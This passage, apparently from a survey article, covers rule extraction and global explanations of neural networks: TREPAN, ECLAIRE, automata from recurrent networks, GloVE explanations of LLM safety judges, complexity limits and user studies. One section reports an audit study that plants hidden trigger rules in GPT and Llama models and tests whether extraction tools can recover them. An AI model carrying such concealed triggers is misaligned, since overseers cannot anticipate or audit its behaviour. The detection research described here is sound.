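| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

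TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though on promoters the difference could be due to chance. They were also smaller, with 10 tests on protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5. An ordinary tree has fewer examples to learn from as it grows, while TREPAN can generate as many as it needs.

On promoters, TREPAN's accuracy was higher than its fidelity. There are only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, one of them was right. The figures in the table imply that the tree was right in about 40% of the disagreements. Those cases help someone who wants a good classifier, but each one makes the tree a less faithful explanation of the network.

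These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons, and the data were tables with 13 to 64 columns. TREPAN also generates the value of each feature separately, so some of its examples may combine values that never occur together. With text, it could combine words that no reviewer would use together, and the tree would then have to match the network's output on nonsensical text.

### Turning neurons into rules

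Decompositional methods produce rules for each neuron and chain them together. The invented classifier can be written as a small network in which a hidden neuron n fires (outputs 1) when b + u is above 1.5, and the output neuron fires when 2h − u − 2n is above 0.

One approach is to search for combinations of inputs that are enough to make a neuron fire. The hidden neuron fires only when "but" and "unfulfilling" are both present, because either word alone gives 1, which is too little, and together they give 2. For the output neuron, "handsome" is enough as long as n is 0, because the total is then 1 or 2. If n is 1, the total is never above 0, so the output rule is "handsome AND NOT n". Replacing n with "but AND unfulfilling" gives the exact rule for the whole classifier.

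M-of-N rules make such descriptions shorter. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for each of "dull", "clumsy" and "tedious", and fires when the total exceeds 1.5. Ordinary rules would have to list all three pairs of words, but the single M-of-N rule "at least 2 of {dull, clumsy, tedious}" covers them all.

The search is simple here because the invented neurons are either on or off. Neurons in real networks usually produce a range of values, so the rules have to use thresholds, such as "neuron 7 is above 0.4".

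Hailesilassie (2016) reviewed rule extraction and found little work on networks with several hidden layers, and Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, observed that most researchers had focused on networks with only one. Their method works backwards from the output. It fits decision trees that predict the class from the last hidden layer, then replaces each condition in the resulting rules with rules about the layer before, until the rules refer only to the inputs. The rule set can grow very quickly, since a rule with two conditions expands into nine combinations if each condition is replaced by three rules.

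Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a method called ECLAIRE, which translates whole rules instead of single conditions:

1. Run the training data through the network, and save its predictions and the activations of every hidden layer.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from that layer's activations. This gives rules such as "if neuron 3 is above 0.5 and neuron 8 is below 0.2, predict positive".
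3. For each of these rules, mark the training examples that meet its whole condition. Fit a second tree that predicts the marks from the original inputs.
4. Each path to "condition met" in the second tree becomes a final rule, with the prediction from step 2.
5. Pool the rules from all layers. For a new input, the rules that apply to it vote, and a default label covers inputs that match no rule.

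In the invented network, step 2 could produce the rule "if n is above 0.5, predict negative". Two inputs meet that condition, and the second tree would describe them as inputs that contain both "but" and "unfulfilling".

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a plain pedagogical method, a tree fitted to the network's predictions on the training data. Each cell gives the fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets:

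| Task | Plain tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzle | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| Particle detection, smaller dataset | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle detection, larger dataset | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
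| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

The puzzle favours methods that use the network's hidden layers. Each input has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two rounds up to 1. Neither number is informative alone, so an ordinary decision tree has no good first test. The network had learned the puzzle, and its hidden layers made the pattern easier to find. Even so, ECLAIRE used 87 rules for a pattern that can be described exactly with four.

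On the other tasks, ECLAIRE was at most two points better than the plain tree, and it was worse at recognising letters. It also needed two to ten times as many rules. Letting ECLAIRE fit a tree to the raw inputs as well raised its fidelity on letters to 64.7%, with 1,842 rules. The benefit of using the hidden layers therefore seems small for most of these tasks. The final rules also don't mention the hidden layers, so a reader can't learn from them what happens there.

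The tissue-type task also shows that fidelity can be misleading when one answer is very common. In that dataset, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules, which were right 88.9% of the time.

### Methods that mix the two approaches

Eclectic methods use the network's internals but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. For example, DEDEC analyses the network's weights to rank the inputs for use in the rules.

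The boundaries between these families are blurry. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call M-of-N extraction decompositional, while Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it eclectic. The first group calls validity interval analysis eclectic, and the second calls it pedagogical. This analysis checks a proposed rule by computing the range of outputs the network could produce when the rule's condition holds. With "but" and "unfulfilling" both present, the invented classifier's score is 2h − 3, which lies between −3 and −1 whatever h is. That proves the rule "but AND unfulfilling → negative" without testing any examples.

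### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one. Rules about a fixed set of features don't suit it well, because sequences can have any length and the order of their symbols can matter. Researchers often describe the network with a finite automaton instead. An automaton has a limited number of states, each labeled "accept" or "reject", and a rule for choosing the next state from the current state and symbol.

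An automaton that reads reviews word by word and matches the invented classifier must track which of the three active words have appeared. There are eight possible combinations of these words, but seven states are enough. Once "but" and "unfulfilling" have both appeared, the prediction stays negative whatever comes next, so the two combinations that include both words can share a state.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular sequence, which requires running the network once. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every possible sequence, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using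 Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and describes equivalence queries as generally intractable.

Weiss and colleagues therefore answer equivalence queries approximately. They build a second automaton by dividing the network's possible states into regions, starting with one. When the two automata give different answers for a sequence, the program runs the network on it. If the automaton from L* was wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample that L* uses to revise its automaton. Otherwise, the program splits a region of the second automaton. Every counterexample therefore shows a real error in the automaton from L*. But even if the two automata become equivalent, the network may still differ from both.

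The method recovered the exact automaton for networks trained on seven small benchmark languages. For larger random languages, it recovered the target in 36 of 54 experiments. Weiss and colleagues also trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this at every depth, and each proposed automaton was correct only up to some level of nesting. Each counterexample raised that level by one, up to eight. The final automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training sequences.

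One of the counterexamples was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly. A network for recognising simple email addresses had perfect scores on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the method soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no "@". The extraction failed on this network, since the last complete automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data, but the queries were still a good way to find the network's mistakes.

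### Combining explanations of single predictions

A global account can also come from explanations of many predictions. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced LIME, chooses a few highlighted texts to represent a whole model. It runs LIME on every text, adds up the sizes of each word's scores to get that word's importance, and picks texts whose highlighted words together cover as much importance as possible.

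Suppose there are three reviews and room to show two:

| Review | Words with non-zero scores | Importance covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | handsome (2), unfulfilling (−2) | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| B | handsome (2), but (−1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| C | dull (−1.5) | 1.5 |

"Handsome" has an importance of 4 because it scores 2 in two reviews. SP-LIME picks A first. Since A already covers "handsome", B would add only "but", which has an importance of 1, so SP-LIME picks C next.

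Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME's selection of texts by asking people to choose the better of two classifiers, one of which had learned from biased data. With SP-LIME's selection, 89% chose correctly, compared with 75% with random texts. Choosing the texts carefully helped, but the reader still has to work out the general rule from them.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) write out the general rules in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. They study two language models, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, that judge whether a prompt is harmful. They first explain individual decisions. A separate language model lists concepts that support each possible verdict, and LIME finds the words that affected the judge's verdict. They then drop any concept that those words don't support.

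For example, a judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The explanation was "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

Their second program, GloVE, merges many such explanations. It groups similar concepts, has a language model suggest labels for each group, and keeps the label that follows from the most concepts in the group. After several rounds, it reads off rules in the form "harmful IF this concept is present DESPITE one of these others". Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to important words. The table shows the fidelity of each:

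| Dataset | Granite, GloVE | Granite, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

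The highest scores are less impressive because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests. A competent judge labels nearly all of them harmful, and a rule set that ignored the prompt could do the same. XSTest is more demanding because it includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and GloVE's fidelity there was only 0.74 and 0.60.

GELPE matched or beat GloVE on six of the seven datasets for LlamaGuard. On three of these, though, GELPE scored very low on F1, a measure that falls when rules miss most cases of the class in question. On XSTest, for example, its F1 score was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE.

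Gajcin and colleagues also showed the rules for XSTest to 18 of their own colleagues, who predicted a judge's verdict on ten prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, not a significant difference. Participants struggled to understand GloVE's rules, but the rules' low fidelity on this dataset would have limited even someone who applied them perfectly.

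### Searching for planted rules

When nobody knows a model's real rules, an agreement score can't show whether the extracted rules have the right conditions. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) therefore planted known rules in five GPT and Llama models and tested whether extraction programs could find them.

The programs need numbers, so Sovrano first turned text into scores. Each model rated thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or controversial the topic is. The model then explained each topic, and Sovrano measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of the explanation. (Three further scores came from a language model acting as a judge.)

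To plant a rule, Sovrano added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's scores met a condition. For example, when a topic was uncommon and had a positive rating, the instruction was to write several paragraphs. Three sets of instructions produced 14 pairs, each with a trigger and the output it affected.

RuleFit, an existing program, learns many decision trees and turns their paths into candidate rules. It then fits a linear model to the output, with a penalty that removes most of the rules. Sovrano's program, RuleSHAP, first uses SHAP to estimate how important each property is. It makes important properties more likely to appear in the trees, and changes the penalty so that rules about them are more likely to survive:

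minimise ½‖v − Xw‖² + α Σ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

Here v is the measured output, X records which rules apply to which topics, and wⱼ is the weight of rule j. ρⱼ is the average importance of the properties in that rule, α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If ρ is 0.5 for one rule and 0.05 for another, the penalty on the second is about ten times as large for the same weight.

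The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank at 1, which scores a trigger as 1 if the top-ranked rule matches it exactly and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the five models, RuleFit scored 0.314 and RuleSHAP 0.571, or 22 and 40 of the 70 cases. Most of the gain came from making the trees favour important properties. Without that step, RuleSHAP found one of the 14 triggers in Llama-3.1 8B, while the full version found seven. Plain decision trees found none in any model.

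| Kind of trigger | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One property | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two properties together | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Includes separate values of a property, such as 1, 3 or 5 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

RuleFit got worse with each increase in complexity, while RuleSHAP got worse only on the hardest kind. Separate values such as 1, 3 and 5 are difficult because a tree tests whether a score is above or below a threshold, so it needs several tests to pick them out.

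The two programs were almost equal on another measure, how well the top rule picked out the topics that had set off the trigger. Sovrano measured this with a correlation in which 1 is perfect, and the median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. Most of the rules that failed the exact test had only one wrong condition or threshold. RuleFit often found a rule that worked about as well as the planted one but gave a different reason.

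The test was easier than auditing an unknown model, because every trigger used the same 11 properties that the programs searched. The programs could not have found a rule about anything else, such as the wording of the question. Sovrano's software, rather than the models, also checked each trigger's condition and added the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the programs can recover a known pattern in outputs, but not a rule that a model has learned.

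RuleSHAP also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules for each model, far too many to read, so a reader would have to rely on the ranking.

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models without planted triggers. GPT-4o wrote longer and more readable explanations of common topics, and Llama-3.1 8B wrote less readable explanations of controversial topics. For Llama, the effects of the extracted rules went in the same direction on new topics 97% of the time, so the patterns were stable, though they still describe only inputs and outputs.

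## Why complex models are hard to reduce to rules

RuleSHAP's rule sets were too long to read. A better program might find shorter ones, but some networks can't be described by any short set of ordinary "if A and B, then C" rules.

### Rule sets that grow exponentially

Suppose a neuron has 20 yes/no inputs and fires when at least 10 of them are on. An "and" rule for this neuron must include at least 10 inputs, because the neuron might not fire with fewer. Each of the 184,756 ways to choose 10 inputs out of 20 needs its own rule, since no other rule applies when exactly those 10 are on. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 10 of these 20", describes the same neuron completely.

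Parity is even harder to reduce to rules. A parity function outputs "yes" when an odd number of inputs are on, so changing any one input changes the output. With 20 inputs, every "and" rule therefore has to include all 20, and covering every odd combination takes 524,288 rules. A network can compute this with 20 hidden neurons. Neuron k fires when at least k inputs are on, and the output adds the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With five inputs on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four on it is 0. M-of-N rules help here too if they can use "exactly" as well as "at least". Ten "exactly" rules are enough, one for each odd number from 1 to 19.

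A richer rule language gives the extraction program more rules to search through. Alexander and Mozer calculated in 1994 that a neuron with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible M-of-N rules, and used the neuron's weights to narrow the search. Most neurons also give their inputs unequal weights, which M-of-N rules can only approximate. Oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, can describe any such neuron exactly. But an oblique rule then just restates the neuron's formula, so it is no easier to understand than the weights.

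### Exact conversions

In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) convert whole networks into decision trees that give the same output for every input. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. While the same neurons are active, the whole network computes a single set of weighted sums. Their program, EC-DT, builds a tree that tests whether each neuron is active, so each path through the tree corresponds to one pattern of active neurons.

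A network with n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. On a particle physics dataset, the conversion took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden neurons, 34 minutes for 20, and about 24 days for 30. The time roughly doubled with each extra neuron, and at that rate 40 neurons would take about 65 years.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest converting only the path for the input being explained. The program runs the network once, records which neurons are active, and writes down the matching conditions. This took 0.0035 seconds on average, and the rule is still exact. However, the rule has roughly one condition per hidden neuron, so explaining one prediction of a network with a million hidden neurons would take about a million conditions.

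Rules for models that read sequences are usually written as automata or as formulas in temporal logic, which can state conditions about order, such as "every b comes directly after an a". *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that some transformers are exponentially smaller than any equivalent temporal logic formula and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton.

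Their proof uses transformers that check long sequences of numbered cells. If each cell number has N binary digits, there can be 2^N cells, and that many binary cells can hold a counter with 2^(2^N) values. The transformers accept only sequences long enough to run through the whole counter. Any automaton that accepts at least one sequence must accept one shorter than its number of states, so an automaton that accepts the same sequences as the transformer needs more states than the counter has values. When N is 10, the counter has about 10³⁰⁸ values.

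The proof concerns specially built transformers of a simplified kind, in which each position attends to exactly one other. Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that every transformer with fixed numerical precision has an equivalent formula at most exponentially larger than the transformer. An exact formula therefore always exists for these transformers, but it may be far too long to write down.

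### Checking that a rule always holds

A rule can hold for every input anyone has tried and still fail on another. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether given rules hold for a ReLU network on every input is co-NP-complete. A single input that breaks a rule disproves it, but no known method can quickly confirm a true rule for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

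The proof turns a famous hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Wurm builds a network for each puzzle:

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The network computes f(2x − 1) for "true" and f(1 − 2x) for "false", where f changes negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1. At most one of the two results is positive.
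2. For each clause, the network adds the three matching results and applies f again.
3. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when the 3SAT puzzle has no solution. For example, with the clauses "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C", the inputs (1, 1, 0) give clause values of 1 and 0, so the output is 0. The inputs (1, 0, 0) give 1 and 1, so the output is 1 and the rule is false. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

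This is a worst-case result about networks designed to encode puzzles. It doesn't show that checking is hard for a typical trained network or for any particular rule. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes validity interval analysis, which can prove some rules using linear programming, a fast and standard technique.

Random testing is another option if occasional exceptions are acceptable. If a rule holds on 3,000 random inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of such inputs. The exceptions could still include the case someone cares about, which is also the weakness of anchors with imperfect precision.

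### Hard questions about single predictions

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer several questions about different models with yes/no inputs. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the model, and the other entries name classes of problems that probably have no fast method:

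| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the prediction? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the prediction? | fast | fast | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features are positive? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

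Answering the second question means checking whether an anchor's precision is exactly 1, and answering the last means calculating an anchor's precision. The class Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP, so finding the shortest perfect anchor for a network is probably harder than checking one. Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, under standard assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights.

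Accepting a larger set of features doesn't necessarily make the problem easy. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that with n input features, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a sufficient set within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest. For 10,000 features, that guarantee would allow a set almost 100 times as large as necessary. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives hardness results for the weaker goal of finding a set from which no feature can be dropped, even if a smaller set exists. These results cover tree ensembles as well as neural networks, so the difficulty can arise even when a model consists entirely of small, readable trees.

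Translating a network into rules doesn't guarantee that questions about it become easy to answer. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves NP-hardness results for questions about networks and also about decision lists, which are ordered lists of "if … then … else" rules.

After a program has labelled inputs by running the network, finding the shortest rules that fit these examples is also hard. *Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity* (2011) proves that finding the smallest committee of rules that fits the examples is NP-hard, and cites a similar result from 1987 for ordinary rule sets. The problem is hard even when the labels come from simple "and" rules. In practice, programs such as TREPAN pick one good condition at a time, which can make the tree longer than necessary.

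### Text has no ready-made conditions

Before a program can extract rules, someone has to decide what the rules' conditions can refer to. For a table of loan applicants, they can refer to named columns, such as age and income. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most extraction methods expect this type of input, with yes/no values or a few categories, and that users usually have to convert other inputs first. A language model's calculations start from embeddings, so an exact rule for it might begin "if the 212th number in the third word's embedding is above 0.4", which would mean nothing to a reader.

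Conditions that check which words are present are easier to read, but they ignore word order. Conditions on ordered pairs of words would capture some of that order, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs, and a program would still treat "dull" and "tedious" as unrelated.

Another option is to learn the predicates, the properties that a rule's conditions test for. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) turned hand-written rules into a network, trained it, and then extracted modified versions of the original rules, along with new rules describing features the network had constructed during training. Among more recent methods, GloVE uses a language model to propose concepts, and the rules for attention heads use sparse autoencoder features.

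Learned predicates make rules shorter by moving some of the complexity into the predicates. The rule "if the review is sarcastic, predict negative" is short because something else, often another neural network, recognises sarcasm. A reader would have to trust that this other network and the explained model treat the same reviews as sarcastic. In the extreme case, the rule "predict positive if the review is favourable" would have high fidelity to any good sentiment classifier, but it would not explain why the classifier favours "film" over "movie".

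### Fidelity against length

Nguyen and colleagues compared EC-DT with two other programs. C5 fits an ordinary tree to the network's outputs, with one input feature per condition. Extended C-Net uses the hidden layers and produces conditions on weighted sums of features. Each cell gives the fidelity, followed by the average number of rules and of conditions per rule:

| Task | C5 | Extended C-Net | EC-DT |
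|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 99.95% (2.5 rules, 1.2 conditions) | 99.96% (2.1 rules, 6.0 conditions) | 100% (13.5 rules, 11 conditions) |
| Skin colour | 91.9% (48 rules, 2.6 conditions) | 92.6% (7.7 rules, 5.3 conditions) | 100% (29 rules, 11 conditions) |
| Balance scale | 84.6% (19 rules, 2.9 conditions) | 97.5% (9.2 rules, 7.3 conditions) | 100% (20 rules, 10 conditions) |
| Particle physics | 84.9% (86 rules, 6.7 conditions) | 86.8% (43 rules, 9.3 conditions) | 100% (110 rules, 11 conditions) |

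The skin-colour network decides whether a pixel shows human skin. One C5 rule has three conditions: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. The corresponding rule from Extended C-Net has six conditions, such as 0.30 × blue − 0.66 × green + 0.32 × red > 4.22, and the one from EC-DT has 11. Only the EC-DT rule is exact, but the C5 rule is the easiest to read.

The trade-off between fidelity and length depends on the task and the rule language. For room occupancy, a simple boundary separates the two classes, so two or three short rules match the network almost perfectly. On the balance task, Extended C-Net had higher fidelity than C5 with half as many rules, because C5 needs many small steps to approximate a slanted boundary. Extended C-Net's individual rules were longer, though, so which set is simpler depends on whether the reader finds a few long rules or many short ones easier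 to follow.

Nguyen and colleagues also drew the skin-colour rules as regions on a map of colours, with red fixed at its maximum. The exact rule appears as an irregular patch that a reader can see at a glance. This works for three features, but a text classifier with thousands of features can't be drawn this way.

### Different rules, same predictions

Two programs can produce rules that match a network equally well but explain its predictions differently. On the occupancy task, the fidelity of C5 and Extended C-Net differed by 0.01 percentage points, but C5's rules used about one simple condition each, while Extended C-Net's used six weighted sums. For the invented review classifier, two different rules each had a fidelity of 7/8, but only one included "unfulfilling".

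A developer can often decide between two rule sets by running the model on inputs for which the rules give different predictions. For the invented classifier, this would show that both rules are incomplete. In a real dataset, such inputs may be rare or unnatural. If every review that contains "dull" also contains "boring", only an artificial text can show which word the model relies on.

Wurm proved that any finite set of the usual kinds of rules that is true of one ReLU network is also true of another with different outputs, unless the first network always gives the same output. The proof takes a small region of inputs where the output varies but each rule's condition either holds throughout or fails throughout. It then creates a new network by shifting the inputs slightly within this region before they reach the original one. The new network gives different outputs for some inputs, but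 only outputs that the original already gave somewhere in the region, so every rule is still true. The theorem applies to numerical outputs, because a rule can limit the output to a range but can't specify how it varies within that range. A classifier's labels don't vary in this way, so EC-DT can still reproduce them exactly.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

A model's method can be hard to reduce to rules even when the task has a short textbook procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced activations with ones from other prompts to find which parts of each model mattered. In Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for accurate answers on each of the four operations.

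Many of these neurons follow recognisable patterns. One is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the numbers, such as whether it is even. The researchers defined types of pattern, which they call heuristics, and assigned a neuron to a type if its activity overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the pattern. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

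The model combines several heuristics to answer a sum because no single one is enough. Suppose one neuron raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, another raises every answer that ends in 8, and a third raises every answer from 155 to 165. Only 158 gets all three increases, so the model chooses it. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums that heuristic applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The model still got most of those sums right because other heuristics supported the correct answers.

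Knowing which heuristics apply to a sum isn't enough to predict whether the model will get it right. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrong answers had more neurons with applicable heuristics on average than right ones, but that these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. A faithful description would therefore need to include how strongly each neuron responds to each sum and how much it adds to each possible answer. Even a single neuron's rule has exceptions, because some heuristics fail to activate on sums that fit their pattern.

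The rules for column subtraction are much shorter and would match the model's answer whenever it is correct, but they would not predict its mistakes or describe how it reaches its answers. The findings might not apply to every model, since these four process a number such as 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that the model's own abstractions may differ.

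### Models that suit rules

Developers who haven't trained a model yet can choose one that is easier to describe. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) used networks that started out as rules. They reported that the extracted rules closely reproduced the networks' accuracy and were "human comprehensible". Starting from rules gives the network a vocabulary that people already understand, but someone must be able to write a rough set of rules for the task.

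*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains a network to give a short set of sufficient features with each prediction. This avoids a separate search for each explanation, which the hardness results suggest would often be slow. The network still gives a separate rule for each prediction, and confirming that a set of features guarantees the prediction can be as hard as before.

### Is a simple set of rules "likely impossible"?

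Madsen and colleagues write in their survey that reducing a highly complex model such as a neural network to a simple set of rules is "likely impossible". This is too strong as a claim about every neural network, because two or three rules matched the occupancy networks on more than 99.9% of inputs, and TREPAN's small trees agreed with other small networks most of the time.

Large language models are probably hard to reduce to rules, though nobody has proved it. A counting argument shows that most functions have no short description in any rule language. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers, while a text of 1,000 characters can take only about 2^8,000 forms. But trained networks aren't random functions, and the patterns they learn make short descriptions possible. The hardness theorems don't settle the question either, because they concern the worst case and don't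 show whether a particular trained model has a short description.

A better reason to agree with the survey is that these models store so many facts. A chatbot that can name the capital of every country contains nearly 200 separate facts that no general principle can produce. A rule set that reproduced its answers would need a rule for each one, or a predicate such as "is the capital of" whose definition contains the same list. The same applies to everything else the model has memorised, so a faithful rule set would be enormous even if the model were perfectly organised.

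Explaining only one aspect of a model is a smaller task than explaining all of it, but it can still be a large one. Nikankin and colleagues needed thousands of neurons to account for Llama3-8B's arithmetic with two numbers, a very narrow aspect of the model.

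## Whether abstraction helps readers and costs faithfulness

A full test of whether abstraction helps readers understand a model would compare equally accurate explanations of the same model in every form. Experiments so far compare only a few forms at a time, usually on small models, and many measure something other than how well readers can predict the model's behavior.

### Predicting what the model will do

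Hase and Bansal ran the first tests that isolated the effect of explanations. They gave each of 32 undergraduates one of five kinds of explanation, and some students later tried a second kind. Two of the kinds were LIME scores and anchors. A "decision boundary" explanation shows a series of small edits to the input that eventually flips the model's prediction. A "prototype" explanation shows the known example closest to the input in the model's activations. The fifth kind combined the other four.

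The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Predicting new inputs | Predicting edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
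| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes on edited inputs. About one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could also have missed useful effects.

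Anchors did much better in the earlier test by Ribeiro and colleagues, where students could answer "I don't know" when an anchor didn't apply. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time. In one case the anchor was the single word "bittersweet", but the edited review had "teary" instead, so the anchor gave no information about the new text.

All five kinds explain single predictions, so none reaches the top of the survey's ordering. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two explanations of a whole model. In the study, 340 people predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. One group saw a decision tree that approximated the network, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw a random mixture of the two. The researchers chose test items on which each explanation agreed with the network 90%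 of the time, so the two were equally faithful on those items.

Neither rules nor weights worked better overall. With the explanation on screen, people who had rules were right about 79% of the mushrooms, compared with 66% for people who had weights. When participants had to judge the wines from memory, those who had learned from weights did better (72% against 64%). Having the explanation in view made no significant difference to the weights group, but the rules group was 11 to 15 points more accurate with the tree in view than without it, so people seem to find rules easier to follow than to remember.

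The patterns in the mushroom data were less linear, which probably favoured rules, though the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Whether rules or weights work better depends partly on the pattern. If a model predicts yes when at least 10 of 20 conditions hold, 20 equal weights and a threshold describe it completely, while "and" rules would have to list every combination of 10. If it predicts yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, two short rules are enough, and no set of weights on the separate conditions works. Both approaches work for the invented review classifier. A weight of 2 for "handsome" and −1 each for "but" and "unfulfilling", with a positive prediction when the total is above 0, reproduces all eight predictions, as does the exact rule.

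Participants then had to change one attribute so that the network's prediction flipped. On the wines, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. The rules group made smaller changes, probably because they remembered the tree's exact thresholds. But the tree only approximated the network, whose actual boundary was often somewhere else, so a change that barely crossed the tree's threshold could fail. On the mushrooms, there was no significant difference.

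(The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe people who could already read a tree or a list of weights.)

Explanations of the same form can differ as much as explanations of different forms. In Hong and Roth's test, naming a sentence improved a language model's predictions far more than naming a word, and the gap remained when the explanation named the top three of each. Both are highlights, at the bottom of the survey's ordering, so a comparison between highlights and rules could depend on which kind of highlight researchers chose.

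### Decisions and preferences

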